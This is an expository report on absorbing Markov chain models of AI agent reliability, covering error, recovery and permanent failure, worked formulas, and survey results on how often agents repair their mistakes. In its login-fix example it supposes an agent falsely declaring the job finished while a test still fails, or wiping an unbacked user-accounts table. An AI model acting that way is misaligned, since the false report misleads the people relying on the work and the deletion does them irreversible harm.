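# Markov chain models of AI agent runs with error, recovery and permanent failure

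## Agent runs, errors and the question of long deployments

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking an action, looking at the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times in a row. A Markov chain model ignores nearly all the detail of this work and describes the run as being in one of four states: in order, containing an error the agent could still repair, finished, or permanently failed. Given the probabilities of moving between these states, one can calculate the chance of permanent failure over a hundred steps or ten thousand. Andrei Markov introduced such chains in 1906, according to Richard Weber's lecture notes *Markov Chains* (2011), but their use for language-model agents is recent. Calculating the chance of failure is much easier than finding out whether an agent's work behaves like a chain with so few states.

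### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar task as an illustration. The agent opens the file that handles logins, edits a function and runs the project's tests. A test that passed before the edit now fails, because the new check also locks out people who sign in through another company's account and have no password. The agent reads the failure message, narrows the check and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent tells the programmer the work is done.

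An AI agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the language model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a final message. Engineers call the surrounding program a harness. Anthropic and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both use "agent" to mean the language model and the harness together. An agent's error rate therefore always depends on the harness as well as the model. The same model could have a quite different error rate in a harness that runs the tests after every edit.

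A *step* is one pass through the loop, made up of a decision, an action and the resulting observation. A *run* is one attempt at the task, from the start until the agent finishes, fails or reaches a cut-off. The login fix was a run of five steps and a closing message. In papers, a run is also called an episode, a trajectory or a rollout.

Steps are a rough unit, since opening a file and deleting a database each count as one. Wang and colleagues list several other ways to measure the length of a run, including tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes), clock time and the number of changes to outside systems. They conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They also separate the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, since repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. Here, N is the number of steps a task requires and n is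 the number an agent takes.

The second step of the login fix was a mistake, but the run still succeeded. To describe such runs, Wang and colleagues use terms from dependable computing, the engineering of trustworthy computer systems, where they have been in use for decades. An *error* is a deviation in the state of the work. A *failure* occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. The login run was in the *error state*, meaning that it contained an unresolved error, from the bad edit until the second edit removed the error. The failing test revealed the error one step after the bad edit. Before and after this period, the run was in the *clean state*. The return from error to clean is a *recovery*.

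The run could have ended worse, with the agent declaring the job finished while the test still failed. The agent could also have tried to clear the problem by wiping the live table of user accounts, which had no backup. That second ending is a *permanent failure*, because nothing the agent did afterwards would have brought the accounts back. A correct final answer does not cancel a permanent failure. Wang and colleagues count an unauthorized disclosure of data as a safety failure however well the rest of the task turns out. The agent's closing message does not establish which ending took place either. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

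### The simplest formula

Suppose now that repair never happens. A task needs N steps, every one of them has to be right, and each is right with probability p whatever happened at the others. Then

success = p^N

and success falls off exponentially with the length of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls this the "textbook picture". At p = 0.99, which sounds like a good agent, the probability of getting through falls below one half at 69 steps.

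| Probability that a step is right | Success over 50 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

The last column comes from solving p^N = ½ for N, which gives N = ln(½)/ln(p), or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the reachable task about ten times longer. The formula predicts that mediocre agents can complete only short tasks and that very good ones can complete much longer ones, but in both cases a small change in the third or fourth decimal place of p can change the forecast greatly.

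*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the same relation between step accuracy and task length under the explicit assumptions that step accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the agent never corrects itself. The login fix violates the last assumption. One of its five steps was wrong, so the run counts as a failure under p^N, although the programmer got a working login page.

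The assumption that steps are independent is the other weak point. One error can make the next more likely, because the agent goes on to build on a false belief or a broken file. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that dependence between steps can make the chance of an all-correct run much higher or much lower than p^N. For example, suppose a run has two steps and each is right 90% of the time. Both are right in 81% of runs if the steps are independent, in 90% if their errors always occur in the same runs, and in 80% if their errors never occur in the same run.

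This matters for anyone who estimates p from records. Suppose an agent's steps are right 99% of the time after a right step, but only 50% of the time after a wrong one. About 98% of all its steps are right, so an assessor who put 0.98 into the formula would expect 36% of 50-step runs to contain no wrong step. The true share is 0.99^50, or 61%, because no step in an error-free run follows a wrong one, while the 98% average includes steps that do.

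### Markov chains

A Markov chain keeps the two situations apart. It is a process that is always in one of a list of states and that moves at each step, or stays put, with probabilities that depend on the state it is in now. For an agent the smallest useful list has two entries:

```
                   q = 0.01
            --------------------->
   CLEAN                              ERROR
            <---------------------
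                   r = 0.12

   stays clean: 0.99          stays in error: 0.88
```

Here q is the probability that a clean run enters the error state at the next step, and r is the probability that a run in error recovers. The numbers come from a factory-line exercise in the textbook *An Introduction to Stochastic Modeling* (2011), where a good item corresponds to a clean run and a defective item to a run in error. They are convenient because q = 0.01 gives 1 − q = 0.99, the value in the formula above.

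Across a large number of such runs, the share entering error at each step eventually equals the share recovering, so the clean share times q equals the share in error times r. The clean share then settles at r/(q + r), which is 0.12/0.13, or about 92%. At step 69, fewer than half of the runs have never had an error, as p^N gives, but about 92% are clean because most of the others have recovered. Which figure matters depends on whether an error does lasting damage before it is corrected. The diagram can also represent errors that make further errors more likely: a run in error has an 88% chance of still being in error after the next step, while a clean run has a 1% chance of being in error.

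The diagram has no end states, but real runs either finish or fail permanently. Adding these two outcomes as states that a run never leaves makes the chain *absorbing*. Repeatedly multiplying its small table of transition probabilities by itself then gives the risk of permanent failure over any number of steps.

All such calculations rest on two assumptions. One is that the chain is *memoryless*, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state, not on the path that led there or how long the run has been there. For example, two coding runs might each have one failing test. In one, the agent has just broken the test; in the other, it has spent forty steps failing to repair it. A memoryless chain with a single error state gives both runs the same chance of recovery at the next step. This is a strong assumption for a coding agent because, as Bolin explains, its prompt at each step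 includes the earlier tool calls and their outputs. But the assumption concerns only the state labels, so an agent with a long memory could in principle still produce a memoryless sequence of clean and error states.

The chain is *time-homogeneous* if the transition probabilities are the same at every step of a run. For example, if q is 0.01 at step 3, it is still 0.01 at step 3,000. There is reason to be cautious about this assumption too, even before looking at any data. The prompt grows during a run, and Codex replaces it with a shorter version when it passes a set length, so the language model receives a different kind of input at step 3,000 than at step 3.

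"Stationary" has two meanings for Markov chains. *An Introduction to Stochastic Modeling* uses "stationary transition probabilities" for time-homogeneity, and a claim that an agent's error rates show "stationarity" is a claim of this sort. A *stationary distribution* is a division of runs among the states that stays the same from one step to the next, such as the 92 to 8 split above. A time-homogeneous chain need not be in its stationary distribution. Here q and r never change, but every run starts clean, so the split begins at 100 to 0 and takes a couple of dozen steps to settle. Once the chain has endings that every run can reach, all runs eventually collect in those endings, and there is no steady share of clean runs equivalent to the 92%.

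One more quantity is needed, the *hazard*. This is the probability that a run fails at a given step, given that it has not failed before. Write h₁ for the hazard at the first step, h₂ at the second, and so on. The probability of getting through n steps without failure is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

whatever the agent is like, since this is just the rule for chaining conditional probabilities. The formula p^N is the special case in which any wrong step counts as failure and the hazard is 1 − p throughout. Constant hazard and time-homogeneity are easy to confuse. Suppose permanent failure can only strike a run that is already in error. The hazard at the first step is zero, because every run starts clean, and it climbs as some runs slip into error. The risk per step has risen, and not one transition probability has moved.

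### From fifty steps to thousands

Developers test agents mostly on short tasks, because these are cheap to run and people can check the results. A developer or outside assessor might have records of 2,000 runs of 50 steps each and need to use them to assess a deployment in which the agent works unattended for 5,000 steps.

Such a statement may have to go into a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and safety-critical industries often set a numerical target for "safe enough". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To compare an agent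 with such a target, the assessor needs a probability of permanent failure over the whole deployment, but the evidence comes from runs a hundredth as long.

Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 test runs, or half a percent, ended in permanent failure, which is about one failure in 10,000 steps. If the hazard is 0.0001 at every step, a deployment of 5,000 steps fails with a probability of about 39%. If the hazard doubles after step 50, perhaps because the agent starts to lose track of its instructions, the probability is about 63%. If the hazard instead drops to a tenth of its early value after step 50, the probability is about 5%. No test run went past step 50, so the records fit all three assumptions equally well.

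## The absorbing Markov chain and how to calculate with it

Those three forecasts assumed a hazard, whereas an absorbing Markov chain derives it from the chances that a run makes an error, repairs it or fails because of it. Wang and colleagues include a three-state chain of this kind in an appendix to show why detecting and repairing errors matters on long tasks. They call the states clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed, which correspond to this report's clean state, error state and permanent failure.

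### The three-state model

The whole model fits in a table of transition probabilities, or matrix:

```
                  to clean     to error       to failure
from clean        1 − q        q              0
from error        r            1 − r − b      b
from failure      0            0              1
```

Each row lists every possible outcome of a run's next step, so it adds up to 1. As before, q is the chance of an error and r is the chance of recovery. The new term, b, is the chance that a run in error fails permanently, and the bottom row makes failure absorbing. The zero in the top row means that a run can fail only after an error. Replacing that zero with a small probability d would allow for an agent that can cause permanent failure in a single step.

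Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and compare an agent that never recovers (r = 0) with one that recovers at r = 0.25. They chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them. Estimating q, r and b from labelled runs is a separate task.

If 10,000 runs start clean and r = 0.25, then after one step 9,700 are still clean, 300 contain an error and none has failed. At the second step, 291 clean runs enter error, while 75 of the 300 runs already in error recover and 15 fail. That leaves 9,484 clean, 501 in error and 15 failed. After 100 steps, about 5,800 runs are clean, 590 are in error and 3,610 have failed, so 64% have survived. Without recovery, only 11% survive to step 100, and more than half of those contain an error that will eventually make them fail.

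For both agents, only 5% of runs get through 100 steps without any error, so the gap in survival comes entirely from recovery.

### Expected visits and time to failure

Multiplying step by step answers the question for one horizon at a time. For general formulas, mathematicians split the matrix into two blocks. Q holds the moves among the transient states, and R holds the exits from transient states to absorbing ones:

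```
Q =  | 1 − q     q          |        R =  | 0 |
     | r         1 − r − b  |             | b |
```

The capitals are standard names, unrelated to the probabilities q and r. The top row of Qⁿ holds two probabilities for a run that started clean: the probability that it is clean after n steps and the probability that it is in error. Their sum is the probability of surviving n steps.

The entries of Qⁿ shrink towards zero as n grows. The LibreTexts chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves this for every chain in which each transient state can reach an absorbing one. In the example, a run in either transient state fails within two steps with probability at least qb = 0.0015. At most 99.85% of runs therefore survive two steps, at most 0.9985² survive four, and so on. Because failure is the only way a run can end, recovery can only delay it, and the useful quantity is how long a run takes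 to fail.

To find the average time, count the steps that a run spends in each state. At any given step the run is either in a state or not, so the expected count for that step is just the probability of being there. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and stands for the starting position. The sum works like 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) for an ordinary number x between 0 and 1. Multiplying I + Q + … + Qⁿ by I − Q cancels everything except I − Qⁿ⁺¹, and the last term vanishes as n grows. The matrix N is known as the fundamental matrix. It shares nothing but its letter with the N in p^N.

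For the three-state model,

```
I − Q =  | q      −q    |        N =  (1/qb) ×  | r + b    q |
         | −r     r + b |                       | r        q |
```

A run that starts clean thus spends an average of (r + b)/(qb) steps in the clean state and q/(qb), or 1/b, in the error state. The mean time to failure is the sum:

mean time to failure from clean = (q + r + b)/(qb)

With no recovery, this comes to 33 clean steps plus 20 in error, or 53 in all. With r = 0.25, it comes to 200 clean steps plus 20 in error, or 220 in all. Both agents spend the same time in error because each step in error carries a 5% risk of permanent failure for either agent. The agent without recovery spends those 20 steps in a single error, while the recovering agent spends them across an average of six errors.

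One can check the formula without matrices by the method in *Using the Law of Total Probability with Recursion*, a page of an online probability course. Write T for the mean time to failure from clean and U for the mean time from error, and consider what the next step can bring:

T = 1 + (1 − q)T + qU

U = 1 + rT + (1 − r − b)U

The first equation simplifies to T = U + 1/q, since a clean run takes 1/q steps on average to reach its next error. Substituting this into the second equation gives the formula above.

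*Reliability of systems with Markov transfer of control, II* (Siegrist, 1988) measures a system's reliability by this kind of average, the mean number of transitions until failure. The mean alone can make a system look too reliable, because a minority of very long runs pulls it up. With a mean of 220 steps, more than twice the length of a 100-step job, 36% of runs fail within 100 steps and half fail by step 154.

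### Why the hazard settles

Every run in this model eventually fails, but the proportions of surviving runs that are clean and in error settle to constant values. For the recovering agent, 1,000 surviving runs would then include 908 clean and 92 in error. One step later, about 904 are clean, 92 are in error and between four and five have failed, so the proportions among the survivors are unchanged. Since only runs in error can fail, the hazard is the share of survivors in error times b, which stays constant at 0.092 × 0.05 = 0.0046 per step.

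This split is an *eigenvector* of Q: a division of runs among the states that one more step shrinks without altering its proportions. The shrinking factor is the *eigenvalue*. A matrix with two rows has two eigenvalues, which solve

λ² − (2 − q − r − b)λ + (1 − q)(1 − r − b) − qr = 0

For r = 0.25 they are 0.9954 and 0.6746. The larger one is the fraction of runs that survive each step once the split has settled, and subtracting it from 1 gives the hazard of 0.0046. The exact probability of surviving n steps from a clean start combines both:

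survival to step n = 1.0144 × 0.9954ⁿ − 0.0144 × 0.6746ⁿ

The second term reflects the clean start. It shrinks quickly relative to the first because 0.6746 is much smaller than 0.9954. After ten steps, the ratio of the second term to the first is about 2% of its initial value.

Without recovery, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0.95, and the probability of surviving to step n is 2.5 × 0.97ⁿ − 1.5 × 0.95ⁿ. Because the eigenvalues are close together, the clean start affects the hazard for much longer than with recovery.

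| Step | Hazard with r = 0 | Hazard with r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.0102 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.0245 | 0.0046 |
| 100 | 0.0283 | 0.0046 |
| Limit | 0.0300 | 0.0046 |

At step 2, a surviving run is equally likely to fail permanently with either agent, but by step 100 it is about six times as likely to fail with the agent that cannot recover. Without recovery, the share of surviving runs that contain an unrepaired error rises to 60%. Recovery keeps that share lower and brings it to its final level sooner.

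The recovering agent's permanent failures alone would be hard to distinguish from those of a simpler agent with no error state and a fixed 0.46% chance of failing permanently at each step. The simpler agent has a 63% chance of surviving 100 steps, compared with 64% for the recovering agent. A nearly constant hazard is therefore compatible with an agent that often makes errors, provided it usually repairs them within a few steps.

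### Adding completion

Most agents stop when the job is done, and a finished run can no longer fail. To include this, let a clean run complete its task with probability s at each step, and make completion a second absorbing state. R now has two columns, the first for completion and the second for failure:

```
Q =  | 1 − q − s     q          |        R =  | s    0 |
     | r             1 − r − b  |             | 0    b |
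```

The product NR gives the probability of each ending. It multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by the chance of leaving for a given ending on each visit. At s = 0.02 and r = 0.25, a run spends an average of 40 steps clean and 4 in error. It completes with probability 40 × 0.02 = 80% and fails with probability 4 × 0.05 = 20%. Without recovery it spends 20 steps clean and 12 in error, so it completes with probability 40% and fails with probability 60%. In symbols,

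failure before completion = qb / (qb + s(r + b))

We can also calculate this without the matrix. An error ends in failure rather than recovery with probability b/(r + b), which is 1 for the agent without recovery and 1/6 for the agent with it. On each clean step, the recovering agent therefore has a 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.005 chance of making an error that ends in failure and a 0.02 chance of completing the task. The odds of failure to completion are 1 to 4, which gives a 20% chance of failure. For the agent without recovery, the odds are 0.03 to 0.02, which gives a 60% chance.

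Often the horizon is fixed, and one wants the probability of failure within n steps. Adding up the exits over those steps gives

(I + Q + … + Qⁿ⁻¹)R = (I − Qⁿ)NR

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a method for fitting absorbing chains to records of agent runs, and uses the success column of this expression to calculate the chance that an agent succeeds within a step budget. The failure column similarly gives the chance that it fails. For the recovering agent, this is 13% within 50 steps and 18% within 100, approaching the final 20%.

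The chain without completion gave 36% for the same agent over 100 steps. That figure is right for an agent that keeps working for all 100 steps, and 18% is right for one that stops when it has finished. Wang and colleagues recommend treating completion as a *competing* ending and reporting cumulative incidence, the share of all runs that have failed by a given step. They would call a run "censored", meaning that nobody observed its ending, only if it stopped for a reason unrelated to the risk of failure, such as a budget cut-off. Treating completed runs as censored in effect assumes that they would have failed at the same rate as the rest if they had continued. In this example, that would put the risk by step 100 at about 38%, more than double the true 18%.

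The choice of absorbing states largely determines a model's long-run result before any probabilities are set. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro et al., 2025) also uses an absorbing chain, for a language model that writes code and a verifier that checks it. Runs pass through four stages in order, and each attempt at a stage either succeeds, with probability δ, or leads to a retry. Success is the only absorbing state, so it is certain by the same theorem that makes failure certain in the three-state model. It takes an average of 4/δ attempts, or eight at δ = 0.5. The paper reports that all of its more than 90,000 trials reached verification, but these were simulations of the chain itself, so they check the arithmetic and don't test whether a real model might get stuck at one stage permanently.

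Their chain is more realistic than the model with s in one respect, because a run cannot finish in fewer than four steps. With a constant s of 0.02, 2% of runs complete at the first step, however large the job. Splitting the clean state into several stages lets a chain represent a task with a minimum length, but this adds probabilities to estimate. The model with s also allows completion only from the clean state, so it needs another absorbing state for agents that stop with an error still in their work.

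### Which probability matters most

We can see roughly where the risk comes from by halving each probability in turn, starting from q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05 and s = 0.02.

| Change | Failure before completion | Mean steps to failure if the run never completes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 220 |
| q halved: errors half as frequent | 11% | 420 |
| b halved: errors half as likely to turn fatal at each step | 12% | 407 |
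| r halved: recovery half as likely at each step | 30% | 137 |
| s halved: tasks take longer | 33% | not applicable |

Of the three changes to the agent's error behaviour, halving q changes the mean time to failure the most. It also always halves the odds of failure against completion, which are qb to s(r + b). Doubling r does not quite halve these odds, because the b in r + b stays the same. Doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the chance of failure to 12%, exactly the same as halving b does.

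This is somewhat at odds with the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw from their example, that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on the recovery rate. They held q and b fixed and raised r from 0 to 0.25, which is a far bigger change than halving or doubling a parameter. Introducing some recovery where there was none does greatly change the result. But once an agent recovers from most of its errors, cutting the error rate by some factor helps at least as much as raising the recovery rate by the same factor. The chain can't be used to work out which improvement is easier to make. Changing the harness to run the tests after every edit might take an afternoon and double r, whereas halving q may require a better model.

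*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for estimating the effect of a small change to one transition. It multiplies the number of visits to the state the transition leaves, the size of the change, and the difference in the chance of completion between the possible next states. The recovering agent completes 80% of the time from clean and 67% of the time from error, a difference of 13 percentage points. It spends 40 steps clean and 4 in error. Lowering q by one percentage point should therefore cut the chance of failure by about 5 points (40 × 0.01 × 13), and raising r by one point should cut it by only about half a point. Exact calculation gives 5.7 and 0.5. The comparison somewhat favors q, because one point is a third of this agent's error rate but only a twenty-fifth of its recovery rate.

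If the agent never recovers (r = 0), b cancels out of the formula, which becomes q/(q + s). Halving b then leaves the chance of failure at 60%, because every error still ends in failure; it just takes longer. Measures that slow the damage, such as a delay before deletions take effect, therefore reduce the final risk in this model only if someone or something uses the extra time to repair the error.

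### From program modules to agents

This mathematics is decades old. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* credits absorbing chains and the fundamental matrix to Kemeny and Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A textbook appendix, also titled *Absorbing Markov Chains*, traces the layout with Q and R to a 1959 article by Snell.

Roger Cheung of Bell Laboratories brought the method to software in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980). He observed that a program with known errors can still serve its users well if they seldom need the defective parts. The model's states are the program's modules, and its transition probabilities describe how control passes between them for a particular group of users. *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?* (Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur, 2000) explains the construction. Each module i works correctly with probability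 Rᵢ. The construction multiplies each transition probability out of module i by Rᵢ, assigns the remaining 1 − Rᵢ to a transition into an absorbing failure state, and adds a second absorbing state for correct output. The fundamental matrix then gives the reliability of the whole program, accounting for all paths, including those that repeat a loop many times.

Suppose one module reads a record, a second processes it and a third writes the final report. After each record, the program goes back for another with probability 0.9. Because of this loop, a run averages 21 calls, so if every module fails once in 1,000 calls, about 2% of runs fail. Cheung also developed a sensitivity analysis to find the modules that most affect reliability, so that testers could concentrate on them. Which modules matter most is the same kind of question as the one about halving q or r.

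In this model a faulty module ends the run at once, so there is no state for a program that keeps running with an error. Later versions allowed for repair, but only within a single state. For example, Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, treat a component and its backups as one state, which fails only if all of them fail. A model of an agent needs a separate error state because the agent can work for many steps before it notices a mistake, and it may do permanent harm in the meantime.

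The chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, like Cheung's, have separate absorbing states for success and fatal failure, but their transient states are activities such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. A program can identify these activities from the log of a run. An agent that is calling a tool may or may not have an unresolved error in its work, so somebody has to judge the work itself to label the state "clean" or "error".

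## What counts as an error and what counts as a recovery

Two careful readers of the same run's log can get different values of r because "the agent recovered" has at least three meanings. In the login fix, the agent made a bad edit at step 2, ran the tests at step 3 and corrected the edit at step 4. If recovery means *next-step correctness*, the agent recovered at step 3, because running the tests was the right thing to do, even though the bad code was still in the file. If recovery means *repair*, the removal of the specific error, the agent recovered at step 4. If recovery means *eventual success*, nobody can tell whether the agent recovered until the run is over, and the answer describes the whole run rather than any one step.

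Only repair matches the r of the absorbing chain, since the error state lasts as long as the error does. Next-step correctness usually gives a higher figure, because an agent can take many sensible steps before it repairs an error, or without ever repairing it. Eventual success depends on the other probabilities as well as r. The recovering agent of the previous section, with r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, completes 67% of its tasks from the error state. An agent that is one-tenth as likely at each step to repair an error or to fail because of it, with r = 0.025 and b = 0.005, also completes 67%. Success rates alone cannot distinguish the two agents, although errors last 33 steps on average for the second and three for the first.

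### Labelling 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people label 2,518 agent runs and released the labels as TRAVERSE. In 1,851 of the runs, an agent worked in a Linux terminal, which the authors call computer use. In 565 it tried to fix a reported problem in a real software repository, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The terminal and software runs average about 30 steps and come from four harnesses and from models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

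A step counts as an error only if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes the state of the task, which excludes steps like reading a file. It must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. And it must take the task away from any path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the third condition would make recovery impossible, but it is evidently meant in a weaker sense, because the paper allows for a later step that offsets the error.

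Under these conditions, opening the wrong file is not an error, however much time it wastes, and neither is a reasonable guess that turns out badly. Most of the errors that remain have consequences. An assessor who counted every rejected command would get a higher q from the same runs, and probably a higher r too, because a mistyped command is easy to correct.

Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. That is good agreement on material this long, but careful readers still disagreed about a fair number of runs. For the software and terminal runs, the authors also checked labels for every step from earlier datasets.

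The agent made at least one mistake in about 1,120 runs and went on to solve the task in 30.5% of them. This rate was 72% for software tasks but only 19% for terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. An agent working on software that overlooks its error will often see a test fail, and a passing test then confirms the fix. Terminal tasks seldom provide such a check.

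Noticing its own mistake seems to have made almost no difference to whether an agent solved the task. A language model read the reasoning that followed each first mistake and recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged it. Agents solved 76% of the software tasks whether or not they had noticed. They solved 18% of the terminal tasks when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. The paper treats its recovery results as directional because they rest on smaller samples than its other findings. It also concludes that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. The evidence for ruling out the harness is thin, because different harnesses ran on different tasks and a harness can itself provide feedback.

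### A chain built from the step labels

Labelling every step as correct or incorrect gives a two-state chain. After a correct step, the next step is incorrect 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% of the time in the terminal. After an incorrect step, the next step is also incorrect 40.4% of the time in software and 58.1% of the time in the terminal.

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step followed by a wrong one (q) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
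| Wrong step followed by a correct one (r, as next-step correctness) | 59.6% | 41.9% |
| Average length of an error streak (1/r) | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps according to the chain, q/(q + r) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The close agreement between the last two rows is weak evidence for the Markov chain. In any sequence of correct and wrong steps, the number of switches from correct to wrong differs from the number of switches back by at most one, so q/(q + r) will be close to the observed share for almost any process, Markov or not.

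The share of runs with no wrong step is a harder test of the chain. Terminal runs average 31 steps, and under the chain a run of that length has an 18% chance of containing no wrong step, but 55% of the terminal runs in the data contain none. Variation in run length accounts for part of the gap. The rest suggests that the dataset mixes very error-prone runs with nearly error-free ones, which can produce streaks of errors by itself.

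Even if a chain passed this test, we could learn little from it about recovery. If a return to correct steps really put a run back in the clean state, a terminal run would be clean about 89% of the time ten steps after its first mistake, yet agents solved only 19% of the terminal tasks after a first mistake.

The mismatch arises because the annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, and a sensible step can start from a state that is already wrong. Suppose an agent imports a price list in the wrong currency, then correctly adds up the prices, draws a chart and writes a summary. The log contains one wrong step followed by three correct ones, but the summary is wrong.

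In TRAVERSE, about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs end this way, on a step that looks correct. Some of these runs never had a labelled error, since in about 43% of all failed runs the annotators could find no single first mistake and the failure built up gradually. But the two figures together imply that roughly seven in ten of the failed runs with a labelled error also end on a step that looks correct. An assessor who treated a run as clean whenever its last step was correct would place most failing runs in the clean state just before they fail. To estimate r for the absorbing chain, someone would have to review the same runs and record, after each step, whether the earlier error was still there.

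### Measurements of repair and of eventual success

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, come closer to measuring repair. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of tool use: BFCL-v3, which tests function calls over several turns, and τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, as the judge and instructed it to count an error as corrected only if the agent later acted to fix it and the log, not just the agent's own claim, confirmed that the error or its effects were gone.

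The paper gives a simple example of repair. A user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent converted the sum to dollars but set the limit at $20,000. At its next step, it noticed the mistake and changed the limit to $2,857.14.

Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 84% of its runs. It eventually corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. On τ²-bench, where 29% of its steps were wrong, it corrected every error in only 3.4% of the runs with errors, partly because a run with many errors needs many corrections.

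The 18.7% is the share of errors corrected by the end of the run. Converting it to r, the probability of recovery per step, requires knowing how many steps the agent had left after each error. If no error was fatal and the agent always had ten steps left, r would be about 2%. With three steps left, r would be about 7%.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model's next action corrects a failed tool call. They collected 191 partial runs on BFCL that contained a failed call and gave each one to two versions of a model, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful runs. The next action corrected the failed call in 27.2% of cases before training and in 41.4% after it. Both versions started from the same partial runs, so the improvement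 can't come from the trained model having made errors that were easier to correct.

Training also raised the rate of eventual success when starting in error states, from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid, and from 22.9% to 38.5% on programming tasks. Zhu and colleagues created these states by making random bad moves in the game and by having a smaller model damage half-finished code, and they call them proxies for real errors. Across ordinary states from the same tasks, the trained model had the better average action in slightly less than half of cases, so training did not improve decisions in general. In the chain's terms, it seems to have raised r without lowering q.

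Errors that agents make by themselves may be harder to recover from. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop applications and traced each failure to its root cause, which they define as the earliest action that the agent never undid, where the task would still have been solvable without it. They then restored the desktop to points between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, which gave 2,250 starting states. From each state, the agent that had made the error continued for up to 100 steps, with no warning that anything was wrong.

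The agents had three attempts at each state. GPT 5.5 had the best result, completing the task at least once from 25.5% of its states 20 steps after the root cause. Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed 7.7% at any distance from the root cause. When they started fresh on the simpler tasks used to build these workflows, GPT 5.5 solved 85% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69%. As in TRAVERSE, awareness of the error helped little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent recognized that something was wrong, and 12.2% when it did not.

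These rates are low partly because the test includes only errors that had already caused the agent to fail once, since an error that the agent undid could never count as a root cause. Allowing three attempts, however, raises the rates. A 25.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts corresponds to a single-attempt success rate between 9% and 25.5%, depending on how often attempts from the same state have the same outcome.

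A low recovery rate does not show that the errors were beyond repair. In *PIVOTOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) could check whether errors were repairable because they used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which a program can compute the shortest way to finish from any point. They counted an action as a mistake if it made the shortest way longer or the task impossible. They replayed 72 failed runs by Qwen3-8B. The agent succeeded in 8% of the replays without help, in 59% when the program corrected the first mistake, and in 58% when the program left the mistake in place but chose the next two actions. So at least half of these runs were in the error state and not permanently failed, though the agent seldom got back to the clean state on its own.

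### Why the rates are not comparable

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) defines error recovery as eventual success in runs with at least one execution error, and reports it for BFCL v4.

| Source | Agent and tasks | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Several models, software / terminal | The step after a wrong step is correct | 59.6% / 41.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3, tool use | The next action corrects a failed tool call | 27.2% before training, 41.4% after |
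| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B, tool use | The agent removes the error before the run ends | 18.7% of wrong steps |
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B, tool use | The agent removes every error in the run | 14.2% of runs with errors |
| Rahman and colleagues | Several models, software / terminal | The agent solves the task after a first mistake | 72% / 19% |
| *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* | Claude Sonnet 4 / Qwen3-8B, tool use | The agent solves the task after an execution error | Over 50% / about 20% |
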